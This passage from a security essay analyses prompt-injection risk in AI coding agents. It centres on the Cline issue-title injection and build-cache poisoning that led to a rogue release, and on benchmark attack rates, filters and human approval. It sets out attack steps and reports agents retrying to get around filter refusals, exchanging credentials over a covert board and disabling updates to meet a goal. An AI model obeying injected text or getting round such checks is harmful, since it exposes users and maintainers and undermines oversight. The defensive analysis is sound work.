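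*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) turns the rule into a check that software can enforce. Each permission carries labels for untrusted input ($U$), sensitive data ($S$, in this formula) and an external or state-changing channel ($X$). If $\Pi_t(a)$ is the set of labels that agent $a$ has collected by time $t$, and $q$ is the set attached to a permission it now requests, the system refuses the request whenever

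$$\{U, S, X\} \subseteq \Pi_t(a) \cup q.$$

The labels stay with the session after the agent loses the permission, because it may still remember what it read. Sub-agents inherit them, and an agent can't clear them by asking for a new session. Read literally, this rule is stricter than Meta's, which permits the switch from web research to internal systems. The check relies on the agent's memory and caches disappearing when the session ends, so it leaves Bargury's question open for agents that keep them.

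Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security. It warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* makes a stronger claim, that removing any one property "sharply bounds the damage" of an injection. On Kubernetes, an operator can remove A by limiting which tools bring in outside content, B by changing permissions and where secrets are placed, and C by restricting egress. How much this limits the damage depends on which property is removed and which remain, as the eight combinations show.

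### Four hard cases

The definitions give the same result for the maintainers' agent but different results for some other designs, and each difference points to something an operator could overlook. The agents in the first, second and fourth cases below also read text from strangers. The first has a shell and open egress.

| Case | Combined configuration? | Lethal trifecta? | All of Meta's properties? |
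|---|---|---|---|
| No stored keys, but a reachable metadata service | Yes | Yes, if keys available on request count as private data | Yes |
| Secrets and a web-fetch tool, but no shell | No | Yes | Yes |
| All three conditions, with trusted input only | Yes | No | No |
| The three conditions divided between two agents | No | Not for either alone, but possibly for the pair | Depends on whether one session covers both |

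If the maintainers deleted every key and moved the agent to a rented cloud machine, a command could still request temporary keys from the metadata service. These keys count as readable because the definition includes credentials obtained by any means. A search of the machine's files and variables would find nothing, so an operator relying on it would wrongly conclude that the agent has no readable credentials. Meta's wording helps avoid this mistake because it refers to the systems the agent can access. The agent would gain no access this way if a firewall blocked the service or the machine's role had no permissions.

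An agent with a web-fetch tool but no shell does not have all three capabilities, but it can still leak a key. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) traces an attack in which an agent fetches a web page, reads a local file and requests a web address. Each step is a normal use of a tool, and every message is well formed. The leak is visible only when someone follows the data from one tool to the next, so checking each tool's server separately would miss it.

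Even when a careful designer makes this channel very narrow, it can leak private data. The web-fetch tool in Anthropic's Claude chat product was supposed to visit only addresses that the user had typed or that a web search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't tell it to append private data to an address. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found that the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a false explanation of why an AI assistant had to spell out its user's name. Each link Claude followed gave his server one more letter, and he obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

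With a link for every possible character, sending a forty-character key would take about forty requests, while a shell could send it in one. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It was able to fix it by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages because the tool had so few functions.

One of Meta's examples of an acceptable agent is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems but reads only material filtered by who wrote it. The Rule of Two therefore permits an agent to combine code execution, open network access and credentials, provided its input really is trustworthy.

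That is hard to guarantee for a coding agent. GitHub Next's *Canary*, a project on limiting harm from agents, points out that agents are useful because they read material nobody on the team wrote, including logs, code changes, tool output and files made by other agents. Installed skills can also carry hostile content, even though they may look like part of the agent. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested eleven agents and found that such content could cause observable harm in every one. Of the 104 vulnerabilities it confirmed, 49 let the attacker's text into a shell command, 27 disclosed files and 22 modified them. The main tests ran in permissive settings without a person present, so these counts are for agents with few other protections.

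Filtering by author also misses code that never enters the prompt. In August 2026, Willison gave the example of a third-party package whose documentation tells the agent to download model files before running the tests. The documentation says to download them with a second package, which steals data. A filter might catch the documentation, but if the malicious code is in the first package's installation script, the prompt contains no text for the filter to check. An operator who relies on trusted input has to vet everything the agent runs as well as everything it reads.

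Suppose one agent has a shell and open network access, and another can read the credentials but has only fixed tools. If they exchange ordinary text, an attacker who controls the first can ask the second for a key and send the reply out over the network. Each agent's permissions look acceptable when reviewed separately because neither agent has all three capabilities.

Session labels help if the second agent is a sub-agent of the first, because it inherits them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* acknowledges that session labels can't follow data to an unrelated party. In a post on information-flow control, Microsoft describes labelling the data instead of the session. A result based on untrusted input stays untrusted wherever it goes, and a result based on two confidential documents is readable only by people entitled to read both. This works across agents as long as they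 all preserve the labels.

Another approach is to limit what the agents can tell each other. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes an ordinary agent's next action as

$$A_t = \pi(T, U, I_t),$$

where $T$ is the trusted text, $U$ the untrusted text and $I_t$ the history of the work so far. Because $U$ is one of the inputs, a stranger can influence every action. Twin Agent has one agent read the untrusted text and pass only bounded hints to a second, which performs the privileged actions. The maintainers could do something similar by passing on only a package name and a version number. That would shut out most instructions, but a stranger could still supply the name of a malicious package.

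The separation also has to withstand channels that nobody planned. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes an incident in which agents built a message board inside a package mirror, a local copy of a software registry, and used it to exchange credentials and techniques. They built it using only the access they had been given to install packages, without exploiting a vulnerability.

### The attack on Cline

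Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a CI job much like the one in the running example. Whenever anyone opened an issue on GitHub, the job started Claude Code to write a first response. Claude Code had a shell, and the job pasted the issue's title straight into the prompt. The job's repository token could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't push changes, and the publishing tokens were in a different job. The only other secret directly exposed was Cline's Anthropic API key.

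In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) described how a stranger could use the issue title to reach the publishing tokens. The stranger writes the title to look like an error message about a helper package that the agent needs to install. The package's address appears to belong to Cline, because GitHub makes changes from a person's copy of a project available under the original project's address. When the agent runs the installation command, the package's script runs too.

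The script targets the build cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded dependencies so that later jobs don't fetch them again. Every job on a project's main branch can write to the same cache, even if the job's definition never mentions caching. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. The script therefore fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine dependencies, then saves poisoned ones under the same names. Khan had already published a tool, Cacheract, that automates this.

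At about 2 a.m. UTC, Cline's nightly release job loads the poisoned dependencies and runs the attacker's code. That job holds tokens for npm and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions. The tokens were intended for test releases, but they could also publish the main product. This was possible because both marketplaces issue tokens to a publisher rather than for a single extension, and Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release.

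Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach Cline. He received no substantive reply, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within thirty minutes and began replacing its tokens. Rizwan (2026) writes in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, that someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page Cline checked showed no active tokens. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

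At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous release, but a new installation script also installed OpenClaw. StepSecurity's monitoring detected the release fourteen minutes later, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The release stayed live for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token.

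The Hacker News (2026) reports StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts each download as a separate machine, but one machine can download a package several times. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Endor Labs considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service. The attacker could have used the same script to steal passwords.

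### What Khan showed and what is known about the theft

Khan tested only the beginning of the attack, using his own API key and a copy of Cline's repository rather than the original. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, but Khan doesn't report how many attempts he made. He had used the cache technique successfully on other projects, and he inferred the rest of the attack from Cline's configuration.

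Someone else apparently did try it there. Using mostly GitHub's public event records, Bargury (2026) found in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that an account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i", copied Cline's repository on 28 January. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue containing an injection, and about five minutes after that the issue was closed and retitled "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as characteristic of Cacheract.

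The route through the issue title is therefore the most likely explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. Khan calls it the most obvious path but says it's unclear whether the intruder used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, and the official advisory in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) attributes the release only to an unauthorised party with a compromised token. The Hacker News and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), however, treat the attack Khan described as what happened.

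| Step | What Khan showed | What is known about the real attack | Condition that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title leads to an installation command | Reproduced in a mirror | A look-alike account posted an injection | Code tool |
| Package script fetches the attacker's program | Described | Reported by grith | Code tool and open egress |
| Script poisons the cache | Used on other projects | Nightly jobs failed in a characteristic way | Code tool and access to the shared cache |
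| Release job gives up its tokens | Inferred from the configuration | Not publicly confirmed | Readable credentials and a way out |
| Attacker publishes a release | Predicted | Confirmed | A token that still worked |

The ability to run code mattered most at the start of the attack. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in a CI job that reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". If the agent could only have read files and replied to issues, the most it could have done in following the instructions in the same issue title was post a bad reply. Cline says any future automation of this kind will have no shell.

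Open outbound network access made the attack easier, but blocking unfamiliar destinations might not have stopped it. The package came from GitHub, which the job needed to reach anyway, and its script could have contained the whole program instead of downloading it. The cache also belongs to GitHub. In the release job, an allowlist would still have needed to include the registries, and an attacker's code could have published the malicious version from within that job without sending the token elsewhere.

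Cline had kept its publishing tokens away from the agent, which limited what an injection could do by itself, as Willison (2026) notes in *Clinejection*. But the agent's job shared a cache with the publishing job, which would run files the agent's job had put there. This was in effect the fourth hard case, with poisoned files in place of text. An operator checking whether an environment combines the three conditions also has to check every other environment that will run files from it.

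Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. Its release job now proves its identity to npm each time instead of using a permanent token. This second change would have prevented the release on 17 February, because there would have been no old token to use, and grith argues that it alone would have prevented the attack. But malicious code inside the release job could still have published while the job was running, so removing the cache was at least as important.

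## Whether the model, a filter or a person will stop the attack

The attack on Cline that Khan described fails at the first step if the model refuses to install the stranger's package. An operator who gives an agent a shell, open outbound network access and readable keys relies on the model, a filter that checks what the model reads and does, or a person who approves its commands to stop such an attack.

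### How often models obey injected text

Models have become much harder to hijack within a year. The security firm Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark tests how easily an attacker's text can take over an agent. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in this benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, and around 5–6% of the time when attackers made 100 attempts and adapted as they went. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

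Anthropic has since retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models scored too close to perfect to be told apart. It now uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark that builds on a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). In each of its 28 scenarios, an attacker hides instructions in outside content to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or destroy files. Gray Swan and its partners selected attacks that had worked on several models.

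| Model | Tested by | Attacks in the set | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, for OpenAI | 1,810 | | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, for OpenAI | 1,810 | | 8.5% |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and use a larger set of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse on the larger set, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

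These figures mix coding with office and browsing tasks. To test coding alone, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade refined its attacks against earlier models in 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 attempts on each scenario against the newer models. Anthropic ran the test with and without "probes", which inspect tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The table shows the results with extended thinking on.

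| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

About one attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5, but a persistent attacker got through in 13 of the scenarios, a third of the total. The average success rate understates the risk for an operator whose deployment resembles one of those 13.

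Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, though it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A small team may not want to pay for the best model on every issue, so cheaper models matter too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding, but did worse than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly in tasks that involve operating a graphical screen.

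The strongest argument for relying on the model is that these tests are harder than real attacks. Anthropic points out that its test attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

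That defence is weaker for an open-source project, because its CI job, including the prompt, is usually public. An attacker can copy the repository, run the same agent with their own API key and test attacks in private for as long as they can afford it. They then need to post only a working attack on the real issue tracker. Khan tested Cline's job on a copy of its repository.

### A good score on one test

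In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports. In a graphical environment, attacks on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The later Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against Shade. The coding tests may differ too much to show that the newer model was weaker, but Opus 4.6's perfect score didn't mean that Anthropic had solved prompt injection in coding.

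OpenAI's results vary just as widely with the form of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average failure rate as 3.77% when OpenAI's automated attacker hid instructions in outside content. In another test, OpenAI gave Sol a browsing task on a machine without internet access, where a simulated message board was filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed them 52% of the time, but OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

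GPT-6 Astra followed none of the board's instructions, and its failure rate on the automated attacks fell to 0.21%. OpenAI also uses an automated attacker of this kind in training, so that figure mainly measures resistance to attacks like those the model was trained against. Choi and colleagues used a different kind of attack, forged maintainer comments, which often got past defences that stopped nearly every injected instruction.

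### When there is no instruction to refuse

An attacker who can put code in a file the agent will run doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works in *Beyond the Payload*. They took 20 real open-source projects and added code that sends a planted secret to a server. They changed a configuration file for installation jobs and a test file for other jobs. In half the runs that file contained the malicious code, and in the other half it called a script hidden deeper in the project.

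They then asked Codex, running GPT-5.4 with permission to do anything without approval, to carry out one of four ordinary jobs. They also varied the wording of the request and the agent's standing rules, for 1,920 runs in all. An attack counted as successful if the secret reached the server.

| Job given to the agent | Runs that leaked the secret | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
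| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

Fixing a bug often doesn't involve running the poisoned file at all, so the low figure for bug fixes doesn't mean that the agent refused the attack in the other 91.4% of runs.

The agent raised an alarm more often during installation jobs than during testing jobs. When it had read the poisoned file during an installation job, it raised an alarm 35.7% of the time and leaked the secret 26.4% of the time. When it had read the file during a testing job, it raised an alarm 11.3% of the time and leaked the secret 51.3% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent is more inclined to check configuration than tests, which it treats as something to run. In the JavaScript project axios, for example, the agent warned the user about a suspicious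 installation script before running it. When asked to run the same project's tests, it executed a poisoned helper file, then kept fixing errors and running it again.

Giving the agent a rule such as "don't execute unverified code" made it raise more alarms but did not clearly reduce the number of leaks, often because the alarm came after the code had run. Very terse requests did reduce leaks, apparently because the agent tested less. In one project, it ran six test commands after a fuller request but only two after a terse one, which meant it never reached the poisoned tests.

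Running tests was also the riskiest job in smaller comparisons with GPT-5.5, with another harness, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code resisted best. Newer models may notice more attacks, but someone attacking the maintainers' agent would be in an even better position than the attacker in the experiment, because a stranger's issue can determine which package the agent installs and tests.

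### Adding up small chances

A failure rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but an agent that reads public issues may face many attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attacks is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 9.5% for 100 attacks and 63% for 1,000. Because $n$ counts only hostile texts and most issues aren't hostile, the chance is below 63% for a project that receives 1,000 issues a year.

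The calculation is only illustrative and should not be read as a forecast, even for hostile texts. Rounding alone makes a large difference, since "roughly 0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. Over 1,000 attacks, the chance of at least one success is 39% at the lower rate and 78% at the higher.

Real attempts also aren't independent. Some scenarios are easy to attack, while in others even repeated attempts usually all fail. Putting the average success rate into the formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one success. For Opus 4.5, the formula turns a 4.7% success rate on one attempt into 99% after a hundred, but the measured figure was 63%. In the coding test with Opus 5, if the 0.56% attack success rate had applied equally to every attempt, attacks would have succeeded in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, twice the actual number.

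Adaptation has the opposite effect, because $p$ rises as the attacker learns what works. A benchmark rate measured on a fixed set of texts can therefore understate the danger from an attacker willing to spend a week on one target.

Dependence also matters when an attacker posts the same text to many projects. At $p = 0.001$, an attacker who reaches 1,000 agents gets one success on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the agents use the same model and a similar prompt, a given text will tend to work on many of them or on none. The attacker may get nothing from most texts and then take over a large share of the agents with one that works.

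### When the user asks for it

The 0.1% failure rate on Gray Swan's newer benchmark is for instructions hidden in content such as emails and documents, where a model can learn to distrust them. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the phished employee gave Claude Code the attacker's prompt, so the instructions arrived as the user's own message. Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

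Anthropic says there was "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch" because the upload matched what the user had apparently asked for. A filter could still block every upload of a credentials file. Like a network rule, it would enforce a fixed limit on the agent without having to judge the user's intentions.

OpenAI reports that Astra resists 99.99% of "direct" injections, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the system or the developer. That figure doesn't cover the phished employee's case either, because the employee wasn't trying to override any instructions.

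Training models to refuse more user requests would help somewhat, but it would also hinder legitimate work. Of the models in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read it. The prompt could now reach those agents without anyone deceiving an employee first, as the exercise had required. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

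### Filters on what goes in and out

A filter checks for only one thing and has no task to finish, so it can catch an attack that the model misses. Claude Code's auto mode combines probes, which inspect the text that tools return, with a classifier, which blocks any action requested by the model that it classifies as dangerous. Users can then let the agent work without approving each step.

Filters have their best results in web browsing. Anthropic had professional attackers make ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 and 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5. With auto mode on, none succeeded against either model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal, given that OpenAI had admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

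Even so, zero successes in 1,290 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%, if the attempts were independent. The result also comes from a browsing test. Anthropic's coding test used probes without the classifier, and the probes reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 by about two thirds.

Auto mode's best-known figures come from tests on "overeager" actions and harmless commands, not on prompt injection. In an overeager action, the model does more than the user wanted, for instance by deleting files to get past an obstacle. Auto mode catches about 83% of these actions before they run and misses about 17%. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Nobody tries to hide overeager actions from the filter, as an attacker would, but an attacker's aims are often more obviously harmful. The 17% could therefore be too high or too low for prompt injection,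 and it shouldn't be used as $p$ in the formula above.

A stricter filter catches more harmful actions but also interrupts more legitimate work, which limits how far an operator can tighten it before users switch it off.

A filter that checks commands is also unlikely to stop the attack in *Beyond the Payload*, because the command only runs the tests, as the user asked. To detect the attack, the filter would have to read every file the command will execute and identify the malicious one. Zhu and colleagues recommend this kind of check for test and configuration files and a lighter check for routine edits, because checking everything that closely would slow the agent down.

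After a filter blocks an action, the agent may try another way to do it. Codex's Auto-review filter uses a second model to judge certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If the filter rejects a command, it tells the agent not to try anything similar. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never did. The tests did not involve an attacker, but an agent that has accepted an attacker's goal could also try to get around a refusal.

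### What the 93% figure means

Claude Code originally relied on people to approve its actions. It could read files freely but asked the user before it wrote files, ran shell commands or used the network. According to Anthropic, users approved roughly 93% of these requests. The company says approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with people paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

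The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Most commands from a coding agent are harmless, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, a user who approves 930 could have either rejected it or let it through. To measure attention, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many of those users approve.

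Approving an agent's actions is tedious. A person has to say yes more than nine times for every no, which makes it hard to stay alert for a rare attack. The tedium may also be why users look for ways to avoid the prompts. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of checking each step. This can catch an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong task, but is much less likely to catch a script that reads a key and sends it out within a second.

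People are most useful when the decision is rare, important and easy to understand. For instance, a maintainer who has to approve each release knows whether the team planned one and can look at what changed. Developers can also judge an agent's commands better than most people, which is partly why Anthropic chose approval prompts for Claude Code. It didn't expect office workers using Claude Cowork to be able to read shell commands, so it relied on a virtual machine there. Sandboxes are the main alternative to constant prompts for developers as well.

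A person who reads the approval prompt carefully may still approve an attack. In the attack with a forged maintainer comment, the prompt included the model's mistaken explanation, so reading it in full would have given a developer more reason to approve the command, unless they opened the issue themselves. Many agents also run with nobody available to approve commands. The maintainers' CI job starts when someone opens an issue, which may happen while the maintainers are asleep.

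### When one failure is enough

Several imperfect checks can together make a strong defence. If the model stops 99% of attacks, a filter stops 90% of the rest and a person stops half of what remains, only 5 attacks in 10,000 get through. This is true only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons, which is why Anthropic has one part of auto mode examine incoming text and the other examine outgoing actions.

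The most serious attacks tend to defeat several checks for the same reason. A forged comment misleads the model, and the model's explanation then misleads the person. If an attacker tricks the user into submitting a malicious prompt, the attacker's instructions look like the user's own, both to the model and to any filter that checks actions against the user's intent. When the malicious code is in a test, the command to run the test looks routine to the model, the filter and the person.

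An attacker also loses very little from a failed attempt. Opening an issue is free, and the team learns of a refusal in a CI job's log only if someone reads it. A successful attack may be no easier to spot. Anthropic notes that when hostile text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on what a single failure can do. If the maintainers' agent could only label issues and reply to them, a 0.1% success rate for attackers would mean an occasional bad reply, which someone could delete. With the publishing token in the agent's environment, a hostile issue has a 0.1% chance of leading to a malicious release, which other people's machines may install before the maintainers notice.

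## The argument that the configuration is exploitable by design

Even with the most resistant model on the market, someone who opened an issue could steal the maintainers' publishing token without anything in the system malfunctioning in the usual sense. When security engineers call such a deployment exploitable, they mean that its parts allow this kind of attack while working as intended.

### What the claim means

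A configuration is exploitable by design if an attacker can cause serious harm using only its intended functions. The maintainers chose to let the agent read issues, run commands and connect to any address, and they put the tokens where the agent's commands inherit them. An attacker who steals a token relies on each of these features working as intended.

No patch removes this exposure, because the software is working as its makers intended. The maintainers can remove it themselves by changing the configuration, for example by moving the publishing token to another job.

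The Hacker News (2025) describes about 30 flaws in AI coding tools that come close to this definition. An injected prompt takes over the agent, which then makes tool calls for the attacker that need no approval. Those calls trigger legitimate features of the code editor that can leak data or run commands. The researchers reported these as flaws. A vendor can restrict an editor feature once someone shows how to misuse it, but if the agent has an unrestricted shell, the vendor would have to restrict the shell itself.

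An agent could be exploitable for years without any harm resulting. Harm occurs only if someone attacks, the model follows the attacker's instructions, and the stolen key is worth using. Cline's issue-answering job was open to attack from the day it went live, 21 December 2025, but the first known injection came more than five weeks later.

### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The agent reads text that an outsider can influence.
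2. Nothing makes the model refuse hostile instructions every time.
3. The code it runs has the rights of the process that starts it.
4. That process can read credentials.
5. The network will carry them out.

If all five premises are true, a single hostile text can lead to stolen credentials. Only the second premise is about AI. The first describes the team's workflow, and the maintainers can check the other three in a few minutes by running commands in the job themselves.

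The fifth premise is stronger than it needs to be. In the "Comment and Control" attacks, keys leaked through the answers the agents published, and an attacker can also misuse a key without copying it. Closing the network therefore weakens the conclusion but does not overturn it.

Engineers usually draw a practical conclusion as well, which is to design the deployment as if an attacker had already hijacked the agent. This takes a further step. Let $p$ be the probability that an attack succeeds and $D$ the most damage it could then do. The expected loss from one attack is at most

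$$pD \le D.$$

Operators have only a rough idea of $p$, the probability that an agent is hijacked, because it varies widely with the model, the task and how long the attacker keeps trying. They can estimate $D$, the damage a hijacked agent could do, much better, because it depends on which credentials they give the agent and what those credentials permit. Designing for a hijacked agent means setting $p = 1$ and deciding whether $D$ is acceptable.

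The step also assumes that the loss prevented by reducing $D$ outweighs the inconvenience of reducing it. This is plainly true for the publishing token, because a separate job can make the releases. It is less obvious for open network access, which the agent uses all day. An operator can accept all five premises and still decide that a particular restriction isn't worth the trouble.

### If the agent reads only trusted text

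If an operator keeps outsiders' text away from the agent, the first premise is false and the argument about outside attackers fails. This is a good objection, and it applies to some deployments, such as an agent that edits one person's own files and installs nothing.

It is hard to ensure that an agent reads only trusted input. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude Code Security Review "should only be used to review trusted PRs" (pull requests), as quoted in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). Anthropic recommends a GitHub setting that holds back jobs from outside contributors until a maintainer has looked at the change. But in the attack on Copilot, a maintainer looked at the issue and couldn't see the hostile instructions because GitHub's page didn't display them.

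Anthropic points out that whoever runs a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the user approves it, whereas a user can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version. Handing untrusted text to a sub-agent helps if the sub-agent returns only structured facts, but it can increase the risk if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's output more than it would have trusted the original text.

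An exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista led to a rule that doesn't require judging whether a text is safe. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who opens an issue can't publish a release of the maintainers' library, so an agent that has read the stranger's issue shouldn't be able to either. The rule is simple to apply to a public issue but much harder for a package with hundreds of authors.

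### If models keep improving

Attack success rates have fallen a long way, but the second premise may still hold in practice. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the main reason for thinking so in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it completely by sending values separately from commands, but David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce. Training a model to prefer its developers' instructions, or marking outside text as data, imposes a distinction that the model doesn't make internally.

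David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as the compiler that overwrote the billing file, by making it check whose authority it is using. He thinks a language model can't be repaired this way, though he says only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never be properly mitigated. The second premise is a well-supported judgement about current models, but it might not hold for a different kind of model.

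Virtual machines and operating systems are imperfect barriers too, but their failures come from defects that can be corrected. Once the makers of a virtual machine fix the bug that let an attacker escape, the same attack stops working for everyone who updates. When a model follows a hostile instruction, developers can train it against that wording, but nobody can show that a rephrased version will fail.

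Improvement also tends to raise $D$, the possible damage, because operators give more access to an agent that has behaved well. Anthropic says that a year ago it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Suppose $p$ falls from 1% to 0.1% while $D$ rises from $10,000 to $100,000. The expected loss per attack, $pD$, is $100 in both cases. Whether access grows as fast as reliability improves will differ between organisations.

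The objection is still partly right. If $p$ is tiny and $D$ is modest, the risk is small and a team can sensibly accept it. The maintainers' case is harder to excuse because most of the damage would fall on people who install the library, who never agreed to the risk and aren't spared any work in return.

### If the tokens expire quickly

Short-lived tokens reduce $D$ but don't make the fourth premise false. The reduction is very small for a publishing token, because an attacker needs to use it only once. An operator who relies on short lifetimes has accepted the argument and is already acting on its conclusion to a small extent.

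### The developer's laptop

Developers' laptops have long combined code execution, open network access and readable keys. Anthropic notes that developers already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. The industry didn't describe these laptops as exploitable by design, so it may seem inconsistent to describe agents that way.

Laptops can fairly be called exploitable by design too. The Shai-Hulud worm used the same combination of code execution, network access and credentials to collect secrets from thousands of machines, without needing an AI agent on any of them. People have lived with this configuration on laptops for decades, but that reflects how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, not whether the configuration is safe.

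An agent adds risk, though less on some routes than on others. A conventional program that updates dependencies would also run a malicious package's installation script with the job's keys. But a stranger couldn't get that program to install a particular package by posting an issue, because it doesn't read issues. A developer reads them and can fall for a false recommendation, but works through only a few a day and may remember that a similar one looked odd last week. The maintainers' agent handles every issue within minutes, at any hour, and starts each job with no memory of the previous one.

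An operator should compare the risk of running an agent with the risk the machine would face without it. Adding an agent to a laptop that already runs unvetted packages raises the risk by less than the full argument might suggest. But if a public issue form can start an agent in a job that holds publishing rights, attackers gain a route that didn't exist before.

### Harm without an attacker

The outsider's only role in the argument is to explain why the agent would run a harmful command. A mistake or an unwanted shortcut could also explain it, and the premises about the process, the credentials and the network would still apply unchanged. The second premise would then be that nothing ensures the model always stays within its task.

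The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national agencies wrote together, gives an example. An operator tells an agent to maximize a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because installing them requires a restart. It has met its stated goal with permissions it was given, but the system is now easier to attack.

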